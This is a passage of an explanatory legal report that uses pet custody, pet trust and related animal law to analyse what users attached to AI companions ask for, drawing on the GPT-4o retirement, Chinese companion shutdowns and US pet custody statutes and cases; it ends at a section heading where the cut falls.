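# What pet custody, bereavement leave and support animal law suggest about AI relationship claims

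## What people ask of the law when they are attached to an AI companion

An AI companion is an artificial intelligence system that a person uses over time for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some people choose a product designed for this, such as Replika. Others start using a general assistant like ChatGPT for practical help and grow attached to it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,506 popular posts from Reddit's main forum for people with AI partners and found that relationships tended to grow out of practical use, without the person looking for one.

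The provider, the company that runs an AI companion, can change it or shut it down. When that happens, some users want the law to protect, recognise or compensate their bond with the companion. This report calls such a request a relationship claim. Few laws or court rulings address these claims directly. The closest existing rules concern pets. The law classes pets as property, but judges and legislators have still created custody rules, trusts, damages and disability accommodations involving them. Whether any of these rules could help people attached to an AI companion depends first on what those people want.

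### The retirement of GPT-4o

The best-documented relationship claims concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5, with no transition period. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that once a consumer's account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and conversations begun with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had restored the model for paying customers. On 12 August he added that if OpenAI ever withdrew it, "we will give plenty of notice".

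On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave fifteen days' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say how many people that was. Organisers of the #keep4o campaign to save the model disputed the percentage in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). They argued that OpenAI had counted some 800 million users, most of them on free accounts that could not select GPT-4o. Both sides may be right, since a tiny share of a very large user base can still be hundreds of thousands of people. Press estimates of the number depend on the user base the reporter assumes, and the only figure from OpenAI is the 0.1%.

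The withdrawal was also only partial. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page, and software developers could still pay to use it through the company's programming interface, or API. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported in October that the oldest API version would end on the 23rd of that month. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 2027 as the end date for the remaining versions.

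Users had two weeks in February to react to the loss of GPT-4o. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition. PiunikaWeb (2026) found Reddit users planning street protests outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described others' attempts to build substitutes. Rae, the subject of BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026), was one of the people facing the deadline. She had gone to ChatGPT for advice on diet and skincare after a divorce, and had fallen in love with the character she called Barry.

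Stories like Rae's made headlines, but they reflect only part of what the campaign was about. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the first withdrawal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% expressed practical dependence on it, for instance in creative work. People in both groups also objected that OpenAI had taken the choice away. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the views of people who spoke up rather than ChatGPT's users at large.

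The clearest evidence of what people wanted comes from a later and much larger count in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Wu collected 61,846 posts carrying the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 27,560 contained at least one definite demand, and a post could contain several.

| Demand | Share of posts that made any demand |
|---|---|
| Explanation, disclosure and responsibility from the provider | 46.3% |
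| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| An end to changes in the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| More user control over the choice of model | 19.8% |
| An end to the stigma on users | 12.9% |
| Rights and welfare, of users or of AI | 12.2% |
| Fair notice and adequate replacements | 11.6% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 3.5% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1.1% |

These percentages are rough. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts, and has so far tested how reliably it sorts users' reasons but not their demands. Still, sorting errors can't easily explain such a wide gap between the top and bottom of the table. People wanted the model back or wanted OpenAI to answer for its decision, and hardly anyone asked for money.

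### What a companion consists of

"Give Barry back" sounds like one request. In practice a companion has at least four parts, and different people control them.

| Part | What it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system that produces the replies | The provider |
| Persona instructions | Text that sets a name, character and manner of speaking | The user, or whoever wrote the character, subject to the provider's own instructions |
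| Stored memory | Past conversations and saved facts about the user | The user can add to it and sometimes copy it; the provider stores it |
| Account | Permission to use the service, under a licence | The provider sets the terms; the user can accept them or leave |

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a user like Rae lost the model but kept her account and old conversations. Even before that, she had less control over the model than the menu in ChatGPT suggested. According to Wu, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that its system could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected.

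New national rules on humanlike AI services took effect in China on 15 July 2026, and several large companies responded by shutting down the characters that users had built inside their general assistants, while keeping the assistants themselves running. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* reports that ByteDance, which runs the assistant Doubao, gave users three months to read, screenshot or export their conversations before it closed the archive. Alibaba gave users of its assistant Qwen no such period, and neither company let users move a character's memory to another product. For *‘I still miss him’*, Fu (2026) spoke to Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him.

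Some users tried to move their companions to another app. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026), a long report based on interviews with more than ten users, describes a woman known as Yezi who paid to extract 35,000 chat records, condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories and loaded the result into a different app. The new version had no sense of time and could no longer tell her to go to bed, but she was happy to have him. Xiaojing, a graduate student, could not transfer her records after 673 days of conversation because another user had created the character and made it public. She rebuilt the personality by hand elsewhere, but it talked nonsense.

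A user can copy the persona most easily and the transcripts with effort, but she cannot copy the model, which was what mattered to GPT-4o's users. The campaign therefore demanded the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work and would let outsiders run it on their own machines. A supporter who renewed the demand in October 2026, quoted by 量子位, compared it to asking to keep the cooked dish without asking for the recipe.

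Nobody has a good count of the people who might one day make such claims. Usable numbers exist for dedicated companion apps. The Next Web put ByteDance's Maoxiang at roughly 3.9 million monthly users in June 2026, down from a peak above 6 million. The number of people with companions on general assistants is unknown. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026, but ByteDance has not said how many of them kept a companion.

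### Five kinds of claim, and marriage

The most common demand in Wu's table is that the provider explain itself and take responsibility. This has no real counterpart in pet law. It concerns how a company treats its customers, so it belongs with the regulation of providers, including the companion chatbot statutes that some legislatures have begun to pass. The claims that do resemble something in pet law fall into five kinds.

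People ask to keep a companion, or to share it with someone else. In a pet custody dispute, two people separate and each wants the dog. Disputes over AI companions have so far usually been with the provider. A judge who awards a dog to one spouse only has to order the other to hand it over, but a judge who awarded GPT-4o to Rae would have to order OpenAI to keep running it or to release it. Two people could also dispute who keeps an AI companion, and Xiaojing's trouble with a character that somebody else had written is already close to such a dispute.

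A pet owner can also set money aside for the animal's care after the owner's death, and a user might want to do the same for an AI companion or leave it to a friend. This claim is mostly an extrapolation from pets. None of Wu's categories concerns the user's death, and the posts about long-term preservation concerned keeping a model available to living people.

Users seldom ask for compensation for the loss of a companion, though lawyers would probably think of that claim first. Wu found it in 311 posts. The #keep4o movement asked the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving subscribers about how long the model would last. That is a consumer complaint about a broken promise, and its merits would be the same if nobody had loved the model.

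A small number of laws and proposals cover leave from work after a pet dies. People who lose AI companions also describe grief, which researchers have started to measure, but they tend to ask for acknowledgement. A woman surnamed Chen told Sixth Tone that society does not recognise this kind of loss. She called on platforms, not employers, to give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters elsewhere.

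The last of the five requests is for access on grounds of disability, and it was the GPT-4o campaign's most explicit one. Organisers called the model a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people and surveyed 604 users. Of those who relied on it for accessibility, 79% reported that OpenAI's automatic switching between models had made it harder or impossible to use, and 47% said that their therapists viewed their use positively. The campaign ran the survey itself, the respondents had a reason to answer as they did, and the therapists' opinions were second-hand. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how many disabled people need GPT-4o. It does show that users already make the same argument as pet owners whose landlords ban animals, which is that they need the companion because of a disability and it is not a luxury.

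Marriage differs from the other five claims, which seek something for a human being, because it would require the law to change how it classifies the companion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found forum members wearing wedding rings for their AI partners, and Thakker, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, opens with a man named Travis who held a digital wedding with his companion, Lily Rose. Marriage brings benefits such as the right to refuse to testify against a spouse or to make medical decisions for one who is incapacitated, but these depend on a legal status that requires two people who can consent. Pet law offers no precedent for reclassifying a companion in this way, because people cannot marry their pets.

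### Persons, property and pets

All of this rests on an old legal distinction between persons, who hold rights and duties, and property, in which persons hold rights. A legal person can own things, make contracts and sue. It need not be human or conscious. Thakker points out that a corporation is a legal person and has no feelings.

The law treats pets as property. An owner can buy a dog, sell it or give it away, and the dog cannot inherit a house or bring a lawsuit. Cruelty laws limit what the owner may do, without making the dog a person. Even countries that avoid calling animals property tend to treat them much like it. Germany's civil code, for example, declares that animals are not things but applies the rules on things to them, with modifications. Pets are an interesting precedent because legislators have protected people's bonds with them without changing their legal status, by giving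 the owner a new right or putting a new duty on another human.

Like a pet, an AI companion is not a person in law, but it is an odd kind of property. A person can own a dog outright, but a Doubao user owns her phone and perhaps the words she typed, while the company controls the model and stores the memory. Consumer sites had received nearly a thousand complaints by mid-August. Some of the Chinese users in 姜's report seem to have sensed that a property claim was safer. To win outside support, they insisted that they were not emotionally dependent on their companions and were defending their "digital intellectual property". The tactic makes sense because courts are more used to hearing about property than about love, but the claim probably covers only the persona and the transcripts, not the model.

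In *AI Companions and Family Law*, the law professor Huntington considers how the law should classify AI companions. If a companion is like a person, she suggests, a court might issue a restraining order against an abusive one. If it is a product, the rules on defective products apply, and if it is a service, the rules on negligence apply. She thinks it is a mixture of product and service, but that from the user's side it is better understood as a person, and that the law should arguably treat it as one.

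That last step is hard to accept on her own premises. Huntington grants that the relationship is not reciprocal and that the user has only the illusion of being loved. She shows persuasively that people become attached to companions and that this attachment leaves them open to exploitation. This is a good reason to put duties on providers, but it does not require treating the software as a person. Doing so could even help the provider. Thakker notes the old complaint that corporate personhood lets the humans behind a company avoid liability, and the same could happen with an AI companion. The history of pets suggests that lawmakers can take an attachment seriously without settling what its object is.

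### Five questions for each mechanism

Pet law consists of separate rules made at different times for different reasons, so a general judgment about whether it suits AI companions would not be very useful. Each rule needs its own assessment, using the same questions.

1. Whose interest does it protect? Some rules exist for the owner, some for the animal, and some for both. A rule that compensates a bereaved owner might carry over to a bereaved user. One that exists to spare an animal suffering has nothing to protect if the companion cannot suffer.

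2. Who bears the duty? With pets it may be a former spouse, a trustee, a careless vet, an employer or a landlord. It is almost never the breeder. With AI companions the party that can do what the user wants is very often the provider, whom pet law never had in mind.

3. What must the claimant prove? Ownership, a diagnosis and a close bond are very different things to establish. Users of AI companions have an unusual advantage in showing a bond, because the whole relationship is in writing. They also have an unusual weakness, because the provider keeps the record and may delete it.

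4. Who checks the proof? A judge who hears both sides will catch things that a landlord reading a letter will not. If nobody checks, a generous rule invites false claims, and honest claimants end up under suspicion as well.

5. Does the rule assume that the companion can feel? Most people take it for granted that a dog can. There is no such agreement about AI, so a rule that depends on the point would stall in argument over it. Many users do not want to have that argument themselves. The moderators of the Reddit forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied ban discussion of whether AI is conscious, on the grounds that it distracts from what members came to talk about, which is their relationships.

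## Who keeps the pet when a couple separates

Most couples who separate agree between themselves who keeps the pet. When they can't, a judge decides, using one of two main approaches. Under the strict property approach, the judge considers only who owns the pet, as with a sofa. Under the well-being standard, which American legislators began to adopt in 2016, the judge also considers the animal's care and welfare.

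### The strict property approach

How a judge applies the strict property approach depends on whether the couple married. Unmarried partners usually sue for replevin, an action to recover goods that someone else is wrongly holding. In *Travis v Murray*, a much-cited New York divorce ruling, Cooper (2013) compared a vet who refuses to return a dog with a mechanic who refuses to return a Volvo. The owner has the same remedy against both. In a dispute between partners, the one suing must prove a better right to possess the animal than the one who has it. A receipt, adoption papers or evidence of a gift will help, but years of walks and vet visits will not, except perhaps as a hint that the couple meant to own the dog together.

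If the court finds that the couple own the pet together, replevin, a suit to recover property, can fail because neither has the better right. Either owner can then ask for partition, a court-ordered end to co-ownership. Since a dog can't be divided like a field, one owner has to buy out the other.

For a married couple, the judge first sorts their belongings into marital and separate property. Marital property is generally whatever either spouse acquired during the marriage, and separate property includes things one of them owned before the wedding or inherited. A pet that is separate property stays with its owner. If it is marital property, the judge awards it to one spouse and can credit the other with its value. In a 2002 case that Cooper discusses, a New York judge gave a wife temporary possession of a Labrador because it had been a gift from her husband, and left any credit for the dog's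 "proven value" to be decided at trial. Few pets have much market value, so the spouse who loses the pet can expect little money.

English judges still work this way at least some of the time. According to Solicitors Journal's *When pets become a family law issue*, courts decide an unmarried couple's dispute over a dog by the same trust principles they have applied to jointly owned boats. Judges have more discretion when a married couple divorces, but almost no guidance on how to use it. In 2024, one judge decided by ownership in a case with a nuptial agreement, and another gave weight to the fact that one party had abducted the dog from its home.

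The strict property approach is simple to state and requires judges to answer a kind of question they answer every day, but it leaves out nearly everything the couple are fighting about. In *Travis v Murray*, Shannon Travis had bought Joey, a miniature dachshund, before she married Trisha Murray. Murray moved out while Travis was away on business and took Joey with her. Travis said that Murray first claimed to have lost him in Central Park. Joey was in fact living with Murray's mother in Maine. Murray argued that Joey had been a gift to her, to make up for a cat she had to give away.

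Cooper made ownership only one factor among several. Under strict property law, he would have had to decide only whether Joey was a gift, and he thought that too narrow for a dog the two women had raised together. He took his test from a 1999 appeal ruling that left an elderly cat named Lovey in the home where he had lived for four years because that was "best for all concerned". Travis and Murray would each have to show why she would benefit from having Joey and why he would do better with her. Cooper allowed them one day in court, and the winner would have sole possession.

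Tranchina's *With All Due Respect, Your Honor, We Don’t Want To Equitably Divide* (2021) describes how two judges of the same Manhattan court rejected the compromise in 2015. One of them had at first accepted Cooper's test. He later held that a dog called Stevie had no right to a decision based even partly on what was best for her, so he would apply property law. After that, the rule for a New York couple's dog depended on which judge heard the case. Alaska had a similar problem. A witness supporting a pet bill there, quoted in KTOO's *Law and Rover* (2015), told legislators that judges without a statute to guide them were "doing all kinds of things" and sometimes refused to rule at all.

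### The well-being standard

Alaska passed a law in 2016, effective January 2017, that lets a judge granting a divorce give an animal to one spouse or make both its owners, "taking into consideration the well-being of the animal". According to Pallotta's *Alaska Legislature Becomes First to Require Consideration of Animals’ Interests*, it was the first American statute of its kind and the first to expressly allow joint ownership of a companion animal. Pallotta works for the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which campaigns for these laws.

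*Divorce Custody Laws by State & Province* (Arkow, 2026) lists eight states and the District of Columbia as having a rule like this for divorces by 26 June 2026. Illinois followed Alaska in 2017 and was followed by California, New Hampshire, Maine, New York, the District of Columbia, Delaware and, in 2024, Rhode Island. Many other bills have failed, including three in Pennsylvania since 2017. A fourth was pending there when Arkow made his list.

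The laws people call pet custody laws differ a good deal. The table compares three American statutes with British Columbia's.

| | Alaska | California | New York | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2017 | January 2019 | October 2021 | January 2024 |
| Must the judge consider the animal? | The judge may make an order about ownership, and considers the animal when doing so | No; the judge may, if a spouse asks | Yes | Yes, through a list of factors |
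| What the judge considers | "Well-being", with no list of factors | "Care", including food, water, shelter, veterinary treatment and protection from cruelty | "Best interest", with no list of factors | How the couple got the animal, who cared for it, violence, cruelty, children's ties to it and each spouse's willingness to look after it |
| Animals covered | Any vertebrate except a human | Household pets that are community property | Dogs, cats and other domesticated household animals, but not farm animals | Animals kept mainly for companionship, but not service dogs, farm animals or animals kept for a business |
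| Can the judge order sharing? | Yes, joint ownership | Yes, joint ownership | The provision is silent | No, though the couple can agree to it |

The bill that became California's statute, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2274*, originally provided that the court "shall" assign ownership with the pet's well-being in mind. Legislators changed "shall" to "may" and replaced "well-being" with "care", which is defined in terms of basic needs in Public.Law's *Family Code section 2605*. So a California judge can still divide a pet like any other asset.

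The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A5775*, by contrast, requires a judge to "consider the best interest" of the animal. This is one of sixteen factors in the state's list for dividing property, and a judge can consider it without letting it decide the case. The legislators did not define an animal's best interest. A later bill in the State Senate would add a list of things to weigh, beginning with whether the couple acquired the animal before or during the marriage.

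The range of animals covered also varies. The definition for Alaska's divorce chapter in Touch N' Go's *Alaska Statutes* covers goldfish but not tarantulas. KTOO reported in 2015 that the bill would not apply to dog mushing teams, which have commercial value, but the definition makes no exception for them.

Legislators disagree most about sharing pets. In British Columbia a couple can agree to own a pet jointly or take turns with it, but a judge cannot order them to, as the Provincial Court of British Columbia's *What you need to know about family pets and the Family Law* (2024) explains. Slaw's *Dealing With Pets Under British Columbia’s Family Law Act* complains that this only keeps the old position. Australia adopted a similar ban in June 2025, and in Maine the judge must award the animal to one spouse only. Cooper had given the reason for such rules in 2013, arguing that shared custody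 would keep two people who wanted to part tied to each other and to the court. Delaware allows shared ownership in a divorce but lets couples end or change the arrangement. One spouse can give up their share in writing, both can transfer the animal to somebody else, and either can return to court if circumstances change substantially.

The ban in British Columbia did not last long in practice. Pallotta's *B.C. Supreme Court Awards Shared Custody of a Dog* describes the first case the province's Supreme Court decided under the new rules, in March 2024. An associate judge ordered a former couple to share their golden retriever, Stella, temporarily, citing the dog's best interests and the affection both people had for her. An animal lawyer suggested that the couple might have had an earlier agreement the judge did not mention. If they had none, the order is hard to reconcile with the statute.

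Several of these laws also address domestic abuse, a purpose that has little to do with sentiment. Abusers sometimes threaten or hurt a pet to control a partner, so Maine, British Columbia and Australia have judges consider violence or cruelty in the household. In a 2025 resolution on domestic violence victims, the American Bar Association called for courts to protect pets' safety and interests in family cases (Insurance Journal, 2026).

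Spain has gone further than any of the four jurisdictions in the table. Under article 94 bis of its Civil Code, in force since January 2022, a judge entrusts a companion animal to one or both spouses based on the interests of the family's members and the animal's welfare, regardless of who owns it. The judge can also divide the costs of the animal's care and set times for the other spouse to have it. British Columbia's legislators refused to give their judges the power to order such visits. Since 2017, Portugal's Civil Code has had a shorter rule than Spain's, with much the same effect.

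### Two Rottweilers and a goldendoodle

An early case under New York's statute was *L.B. v C.C.B* (Quiñones, 2022), a Brooklyn divorce in which the main asset in dispute was a pair of three-year-old Rottweilers, Kane and Cleo. The husband had found the dogs online and paid for them. Both spouses had helped raise them, but he had moved out in the spring of 2021, and the wife testified that he had walked them only about three times since. When pressed on how she could know what he did while she was out, she said she knew how often each dog relieved itself and would have noticed if someone had moved the leash.

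Quiñones gave both dogs to the wife. She looked at who met their daily needs, who managed their health and what their home was like. She also compared the spouses' sworn financial statements, which listed $4,000 of pet expenses for the wife and none for the husband. The husband's testimony also hurt his case because it made it seem that he wanted the dogs mainly as something to bargain with. He said he had meant to let his wife have them if the case settled, and when someone pointed out that they were now at trial, he proposed splitting the pair.

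The dispute over Tucker, a goldendoodle in Delaware, went very differently because his owners had never married. Karen Callahan and Joseph Nelson got him while they were dating. They broke up in May 2022, and Nelson kept him. Callahan sued for replevin and won. On appeal, a second court held a two-day trial and found that the couple owned Tucker jointly, so replevin was unavailable. A third court agreed. In October 2024, Callahan asked a fourth, the Court of Chancery, for partition. Delaware's well-being statute was already in force, but it applies only to marital property.

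In *Callahan v. Nelson*, David (2025) had to decide how to partition a dog named Tucker. Nelson asked her to decide according to Tucker's best interests. She replied that a few courts elsewhere had done this, but that none had explained why that standard should replace the ordinary rule, which is to hold an auction because it raises the most money for the owner who loses. She therefore presumed that an auction was right. But she also wrote that "dogs are property, but they are not furniture," and allowed the presumption to be overturned by evidence that fairness required giving the dog to one owner, particularly to protect it from harm.

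Nelson tried to supply that evidence. A veterinary behaviourist testified that Tucker had separation anxiety, was excessively attached to Nelson and would suffer some stress in a new home. But she had examined Tucker only once and had relied mostly on Nelson's account of him. There was also evidence that Tucker had been strongly bonded to Callahan before the break-up, and Nelson was planning to move house anyway. David considered the factors a Delaware family court would use for a married couple and concluded that none of them justified departing from an auction.

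The couple then fought over the kind of auction. Callahan, who had more money, wanted open bidding, and Nelson wanted each of them to submit a single sealed bid. Nelson's lawyer put Callahan's assets at $2 million and his at $750,000. David (2026), in *Karen Callahan v. Joseph Nelson*, chose sealed bids, because in open bidding the price stops just above the most that the poorer bidder can offer. David expected sealed bids to bring out each party's highest price, which is doubtful, since a careful bidder has a reason to hold back. A bidder who values Tucker at $10,000 gains nothing by winning him for $10,000, but collects the other side's money by losing. Nelson won in February 2026 for a sum that the court papers did not disclose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Boyfriend Wins Tucker the Goldendoodle in Sealed Bid Auction* (2026).

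Both of Tucker's owners loved him and either would have looked after him well, so there is little evidence that property law failed him. A family judge would have had to choose between them on a small difference in the evidence, whereas David had them bid for him.

### Illinois and couples who never married

Tucker's case exposed a gap in the American statutes, which apply only when people divorce or legally separate. Unmarried couples, and friends who live together and share a pet, had to rely on replevin and partition. British Columbia's rules cover some unmarried couples because the province counts certain people in a "marriage-like relationship" as spouses.

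In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to close much of the gap. The Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Animal Custody Equity Act*, Public Act 104-0613, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A dog called Rosie inspired the law. Pallotta's *Illinois Law Expands “Pet Custody” Principles Beyond Marriage* recounts that after an unmarried couple separated, a court decided the case on property grounds, and Rosie lost the daily company of the person who had been her main carer for years. The carer then campaigned for the law.

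In the Act's opening findings, legislators said that companion animals often have a unique role in a household, and that judges could consider an animal's well-being mainly in divorces and might lack guidance when the parties had not married. They gave the purpose as guiding courts "while preserving existing property law principles". They put the new rules in the part of the civil procedure code that covers replevin, a lawsuit to recover personal property. A person who sues to get a dog back in Illinois will still bring the same kind of lawsuit as someone who wants a bicycle back, but the judge will be able to consider more factors.

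The Act defines a companion animal as any animal that people commonly regard as a pet or that its owner regards as one. It lists dogs, cats and horses as examples. Parties can include domestic partners, former partners, cohabitants, fiancés and roommates, if they can show that they shared responsibility for the animal's care.

The judge "may consider the well-being of the companion animal", whether or not the parties ever married. To do so she can look at any relevant evidence, including:

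- who looked after the animal each day, and for how long
- who fed, groomed and trained it and took it to the vet
- who paid for its care
- the emotional bond between the animal and each party
- how stable its home is, and whether its routine would continue
- safety, and how each party has treated it in the past
- its age, and any physical or behavioural vulnerability
- credible testimony from witnesses
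- ownership papers

Under the Act, ownership paperwork "may not be determinative on its own". This is probably the biggest change, because a receipt could end the case under the strict property approach. But the items overlap heavily and nobody has assigned them weights, so a judge who finds that one partner paid for everything and the other did all the work must decide which counts for more.

For an animal aged ten or over, the judge may give extra weight to a familiar environment, emotional stability, low stress and settled routines. This provision reflects Rosie's case. It will usually favour whoever has the animal when the case is heard, which could reward a partner who leaves early and takes the dog.

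The rules on temporary orders may limit that advantage. While a case is pending, the judge can decide who has or cares for the animal, and can allow limited visits, if this is necessary to reduce stress or disruption to the animal. Replevin law also lets a court seize disputed goods quickly in some circumstances, but for a companion animal the judge must first find, on evidence and on the record, that the seizure is necessary. The judge can also send the parties to mediation.

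It remains unclear whether a carer with no property right in the pet can win. The Act allows a former roommate to be a party, but it keeps the older rule that replevin belongs to "the owner or person entitled to their possession". A judge might read the new factors as a way of becoming entitled to possession, or might hold that a carer with no property right has no case, so the factors don't apply. The legislators' statement about ownership papers supports the first reading, while their wish to preserve property law supports the second.

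It is also unclear whether the Act lets a couple share a pet after they separate. Pallotta believes it allows only sole ownership. Its text does not forbid a final order for joint ownership, but it mentions visits only in temporary orders, so a judge may well be reluctant to include sharing in a final one. Pallotta also regrets that the Act only permits judges to consider the animal's well-being, when the state's 2017 divorce law requires it.

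### One dog under both approaches

Suppose Owen and Ruth live together in Chicago and have never married. Owen buys a Labrador puppy for $1,500. His name is on the receipt, the licence and the microchip record. He travels a lot for work, and for six years Ruth feeds and walks the dog, takes it to the vet and pays half the bills. They split up, Owen takes the dog to his new flat, and Ruth sues to get it back.

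Under the strict property approach, the judge asks who owned the dog when Owen took it. The receipt is evidence that Owen did. Ruth can argue that he gave her the dog or that they meant to own it together, and her half of the vet bills is some evidence of joint ownership. If the judge rejects both arguments, Owen keeps the dog, and the six years of walks make no difference. If the judge accepts that they meant to own the dog together, Ruth is a co-owner, and the two may end up bidding against each other, as Callahan and Nelson did.

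Now suppose the judge applies the Illinois Act. She can consider that Ruth has done far more of the daily care, probably has the stronger bond with the dog, and still lives in the only home it has known. Ruth and Owen have paid equal amounts in vet bills. Owen has the receipt, but that can't settle the matter by itself. The judge could send the dog back to Ruth while the case continues, and Ruth would probably keep it afterwards, as long as the judge accepts that someone without ownership papers can bring the claim.

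Ruth could still lose. If she has since moved to a building that bans dogs, the stability factors would count against her. The judge might also give more weight to money than she would like. Insurance Journal reports that in a 2024 Connecticut case, a court applying a best-interests test gave a border collie called Bear to the ex-boyfriend because it found that he supported the dog better financially.

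If Ruth and Owen had married, the outcome could depend on when he bought the puppy. If he had bought it during the marriage, it would be a marital asset, and the divorce judge would have to consider its well-being and could order joint ownership. But if he had bought it a month before the wedding, it would normally be his separate property, and the 2017 divorce law covers only animals that are marital assets. Ruth could then be worse off for having married him, unless the judge let her rely on the 2026 Act instead. California and Delaware also limit their laws to marital assets, so judges there must likewise decide ownership before they can consider the animal's welfare.

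### Objections to pet custody laws

*Best Interests of the Hamster?* (Rosenberg, 2021) urged New York's governor not to sign the 2021 bill, which defined companion animals broadly enough to include hamsters. "Best interests" is the standard for child custody, and Rosenberg thought it absurd to apply the same standard to children and hamsters. A child custody case can involve psychological evaluations and a lawyer for the child. He feared that a mandatory standard would bring some of this into pet cases, lengthen divorces and give angry spouses something else to use against each other. He also thought it unnecessary, because judges could already use the "best for all concerned" test.

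Tranchina, who chairs the legislation subcommittee of the state bar's animal law committee, answered Rosenberg a month later. She agreed with him that "best interest" was the wrong phrase and wanted the legislature to replace it with "best for all concerned". But she argued, correctly, that the existing test was not much use to people whose judge refused to apply it, as had happened in 2015. Only a statute or a ruling from the state's highest court could make the rule uniform. The bill became law with "best interest" still in it.

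State Representative David Friess, a family lawyer who voted against the Illinois Act, raised the question of court time again in July 2026. In *Lawmaker says pet custody law could burden courts, undermine marriage*, Barker (2026) quotes him asking people to imagine the crowded courts of Cook County, which includes Chicago, hearing fights over a cat, perhaps with expert witnesses.

Nobody seems to know how many pet custody disputes there are. The available figures come from surveys of members of the American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers, summarised by Pallotta. In 2014 more than a quarter of the lawyers said they had seen an increase over the previous five years. A survey released in 2017 showed a decrease since 2014. The surveys record lawyers' impressions rather than counts of cases, and the later one came out when only Alaska, or at most Alaska and Illinois, had passed a well-being law,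 so they can't show whether such laws cause more litigation.

Individual cases suggest that the standard can take up time. In *Connolly v Nina*, a 2024 ruling published by the New York State Unified Court System, the judge applied the "best for all concerned" test to a puggle and a chihuahua, and the record included transcripts from three days in July. Cooper had hoped one day would be enough. Yet the longest dispute described here, Tucker's, was about property throughout. It went through four courts and, by David's account, cost the couple tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. People who are determined to fight over a dog will apparently do so under either approach. Rosenberg's objection is stronger for people who would otherwise have settled. If a clear rule about receipts decides the case, the losing side has little reason to fight, but a list of unweighted factors lets both sides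 hope to win. Legislators could reduce this problem by capping the length of hearings, as Cooper did, or by ranking the factors.

Friess also objected that the Act treats unmarried people like married ones, and he advised them not to buy property together. That advice is sensible for a house, but it would not help Ruth, who bought nothing, and the dog needs the same food and exercise whether or not its owners were married. The objection is stronger if the main purpose of these laws is to end a marriage fairly, but the Illinois legislators clearly thought the animal mattered too.

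The hardest objection is that no judge can know what a dog wants. Cooper wrote that there was no practical way to measure a dog's happiness except perhaps the "entirely unscientific method of watching its tail wag". He noted that Vermont's highest court had taken the same view in 1997, in a dispute over a lost dog. A child can talk to a judge or a psychologist, but in Tucker's case the evidence of Nelson's expert came largely from what Nelson had told her.

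Quiñones avoided the problem by asking mostly about people. A judge can use testimony and bank records to establish whether the husband walked the dogs and who paid the vet. This approach is sound but limited, because it assumes that the person who has cared for an animal will go on doing so and that the animal is better off with her, which is usually a reasonable guess. The approach also means that much of the well-being standard rewards human effort. A judge could credit Ruth with six years of early-morning walks, or a user with two years of building up a shared AI companion, without deciding what the animal or the AI thought or felt.

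Other parts of the standard, such as the Illinois provisions on stress, emotional stability and the animal's own bonds, make sense only if losing its home feels like something to the dog. A judge who doubted this would have no reason to give a dog more consideration than a car.

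## Pet trusts, and dividing or passing on an AI companion

Pet custody law settles disputes between living people who both want the animal, but when an owner dies, there may be nobody who wants it. *The Statutory Pet Trust* (Aflatooni, 2011) cites an estimate that more than 500,000 pets enter American shelters each year because their owners have died or can no longer care for them. An owner might want to prevent this by leaving money to the animal, but until the 1990s American law gave her no reliable way to do so.

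### Why a dog could not inherit

Thelma Russell, a Californian, left everything she owned to "Chester H. Quinn & Roxy Russell" in a handwritten will. Quinn was an old friend and Roxy was her dog. Russell's niece challenged the will. The trial judge read it as a gift to Quinn, with a hope that he would look after Roxy. But in 1968 the California Supreme Court held that Russell had meant to leave half to the dog. Because a dog could not inherit, that half went to the niece, who had no obligation to spend any of it on Roxy.

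Roxy could not inherit because she was property, and property cannot own things. *Going to the Dogs?* (Grossman, 2008) describes two rules that also stood in the way of a trust, in which a trustee would hold the money for the animal's benefit. First, a private trust needs a beneficiary who can sue if the trustee misuses the money, and a dog can't sue. Second, the rule against perpetuities stops people from tying up property indefinitely. It limited a trust to 21 years after the death of some human who was alive when the trust began, and an animal's life did not count. Very few dogs would outlast that limit, but the mere possibility that one might made the trust void.

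Some judges were more lenient and allowed an "honorary" trust, under which a trustee could choose to spend the money on the animal but nobody could force her to. Marie Holzmann of Florida left $25,000 to her friend Jo Ellen Phillips for the care of two Irish setters, Riley and Shaun. Two days after Holzmann died, her family decided to have the dogs put down. The dogs were ten years old, and Holzmann's mother thought it was merciful. Phillips kept the money, saying it was a gift. Holzmann's parents sued to recover it for the estate and won in 1998.

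### How pet trust statutes work

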